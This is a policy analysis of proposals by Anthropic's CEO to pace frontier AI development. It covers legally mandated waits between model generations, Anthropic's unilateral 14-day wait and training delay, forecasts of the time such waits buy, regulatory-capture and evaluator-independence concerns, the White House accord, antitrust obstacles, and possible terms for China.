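The trigger is the weakest part of this rule. If "significantly greater" meant an improvement of 10 points on some scale, a developer could make five improvements of 9 points each and never have to wait. The agency would need to measure each new model against the last one that had completed a wait, so that small improvements added up.

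Compliance should be easier to check than under a worldwide pause, because evaluators inside a company could examine which models its researchers were using. American regulators could respond to a breach. The wait also ends on a known date, although the company may not have learned enough by then. In Amodei's plan, separate capability thresholds are meant to serve as the safety condition.

### What Anthropic does alone

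Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law.

| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei asks of every frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a stronger model helps to improve the next | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, by law |
| Training | Next model delayed from November to January or later | Risk assessments, with government power to block training |
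| Outside evaluators | Already working with some | Employee-like access required |
| Releases | General release of new frontier models paused until its filters against misuse improve | Mandatory tests, with government power to block a release |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed training so that it had time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. The delay was not a response to any security incident.

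The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is what one would expect from a company that wants joint restraint but fears falling behind, since it would restrain itself a little alone and offer more if its rivals were bound too. The gap would also fit a company that wanted credit for a gesture that demanded little of it. If Anthropic's competitors adopted the 14-day wait, Anthropic's decision about whether to lengthen its own would be evidence for one explanation or the other.

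Investors did not seem alarmed by the news, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the steps cost Anthropic little, since investors may have valued the security work or expected a short delay.

### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of such waits. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait began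 in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model for superintelligence (ASI) and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but they are not independent confirmation because both come from the same model.

Repeated waits can delay progress by more than the length of a single wait. Suppose researchers work at half speed with the previous model during a 60-day wait for each new one. They lose 30 days of progress per wait, or 120 days over four models. The more useful the previous model is, the less each wait delays progress.

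Both waits are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. But calling four months worthless would be another case of rounding down. In the earlier example, where a year of safety research cut the reducible risk from 20% to 15%, four months would remove about 1.7 percentage points if research progressed at a steady rate. The wait might reduce the risk by more than that, because Anthropic's version lets safety and security researchers use each new model immediately. This would give them a head start of two weeks, or two to three months under the proposed law if it made the same exception.

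Anthropic's six-week training delay gains much less time by this measure. Lifland estimated two to three days, because researchers keep improving their methods while the training run waits, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the gain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, Anthropic loses less of its lead than Amodei implied. The delay may still be worthwhile, because six weeks spent protecting the weights would make them harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon.

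### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for instance through rules that burden newcomers more than established companies.

There are reasons to be suspicious of the calls for pacing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that they may be sincere but argues that extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. A speed limit could help a leader stay ahead if everyone behind it had to slow down too.

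Several features of the plan suggest that it isn't designed to protect leading companies. It applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small newcomer would be exempt. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants courts to hold companies liable for carelessness even when they have complied with the regulations. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits.

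Specifying which models must wait could settle much of the dispute. A rule that covered only models better than the best existing one would let a laggard catch up without waiting and would burden the leader most. If the rule covered every large improvement, including one that merely matched a competitor, it would help preserve the current ranking. Congress could choose the first version regardless of Anthropic's motives.

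### Who should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to the September essay, he objects that the essay's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they get in its way. He thinks the AI industry should not design its own regulation, even with good intentions.

Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argued that evaluators who sit in Anthropic's offices and do similar work to its staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed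 in a fraud scandal in 2001.

Amodei's November proposal to make evaluators compulsory partly addresses this by giving them legal backing, but it doesn't by itself stop them from hoping for a job at a company they inspect. A law could do more by having the agency choose and pay the evaluators and making them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. If evaluators often moved to the companies and almost never reported a serious problem, that would be a sign of capture.

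Karpf's objection also matters to rivals abroad. An evaluator whom Anthropic could dismiss would give OpenAI little assurance and the Chinese government even less.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

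So the accord is mainly about checking and doesn't commit anyone to slow down. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may be embarrassed, but that is a mild penalty if the prize is large. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

The accord now at least has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the auditors get real access, they could later check whether rivals are complying with a waiting period or a limit on training. Their first reports will give some idea of whether they are independent enough for rivals to rely on them.

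### Antitrust law

American companies can't simply agree to slow down. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding.

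Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also mentioned antitrust as an obstacle. Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private pact, but it doesn't affect a company that waits alone or a wait imposed by Congress, which would not be an agreement between competitors. Congress could also exempt narrowly defined safety agreements. The antitrust objection is therefore a reason to put the terms into law, which Karpf wants for other reasons.

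### Terms that China could accept

A Chinese official could find evidence in Amodei's essays that pacing is meant to keep China behind. In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He wants to maintain export controls, and in November he backed three bills to tighten control over chips. Ma Jihua had already voiced a similar suspicion in Global Times.

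Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That may be a good reason for export controls, but it gives the Chinese government no reason to join a slowdown. In the break-even example, the rival had only a 30% chance of finishing first under joint care, so it might have preferred to let the careful party slow down alone. If the terms gave the rival a 40% chance, it would prefer joint care even if it thought the other side's victory was worthless. The careful party would still do better than it would by racing, as long as it valued the rival's safe victory at more than about 0.13.

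A deal with China may therefore require the United States to concede something, perhaps by easing some chip controls in return for inspections. But easing them would also increase the harm if China cheated. Having inspectors start work before any extra chips arrived could reduce this danger.

Contacts between the two governments have not gone that far. In September 2026, as Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack or a breach, but it doesn't slow anyone down. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban, but they had been negotiating that treaty for years, so a hotline alone is a poor guide to how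 soon a larger agreement might come.

### Slowing down within the American lead

American companies could start slowing down together without China, because their nearest rivals are usually other American companies and Congress can bind them all. All four requirements are much easier to meet inside one country, where Congress could define the trigger, one agency could send inspectors, and the courts could punish a breach.

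The lead may be too short for a long slowdown. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay of about four months would fit within that lead, but the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would not. Anthropic hopes export controls will lengthen the lead, which might allow the longer delay, but the controls would have to take effect before the slowdown used up the existing lead.

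The American lead may shrink by less than the length of the delay. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, so slower American progress would also slow them down. If half of their progress came from this copying, a four-month American delay would shorten the lead by about two months. The one-half share is hypothetical, and the real share would probably fall as the gap narrowed and left less to copy.

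Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any plausible lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government was determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Nobody knows whether safety research needs one more year or ten. But Amodei's own figures suggest that a slowdown within today's lead could achieve only part of what he wants.

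An American law could specify in advance what happens as the American lead over China shrinks. For example, it might shorten the wait if independent tests showed that a Chinese model was within two months of the best American one. Companies that disliked the wait would then have a motive to exaggerate China's progress, much as American experts overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s, so the tests should not depend on the companies' own estimates.
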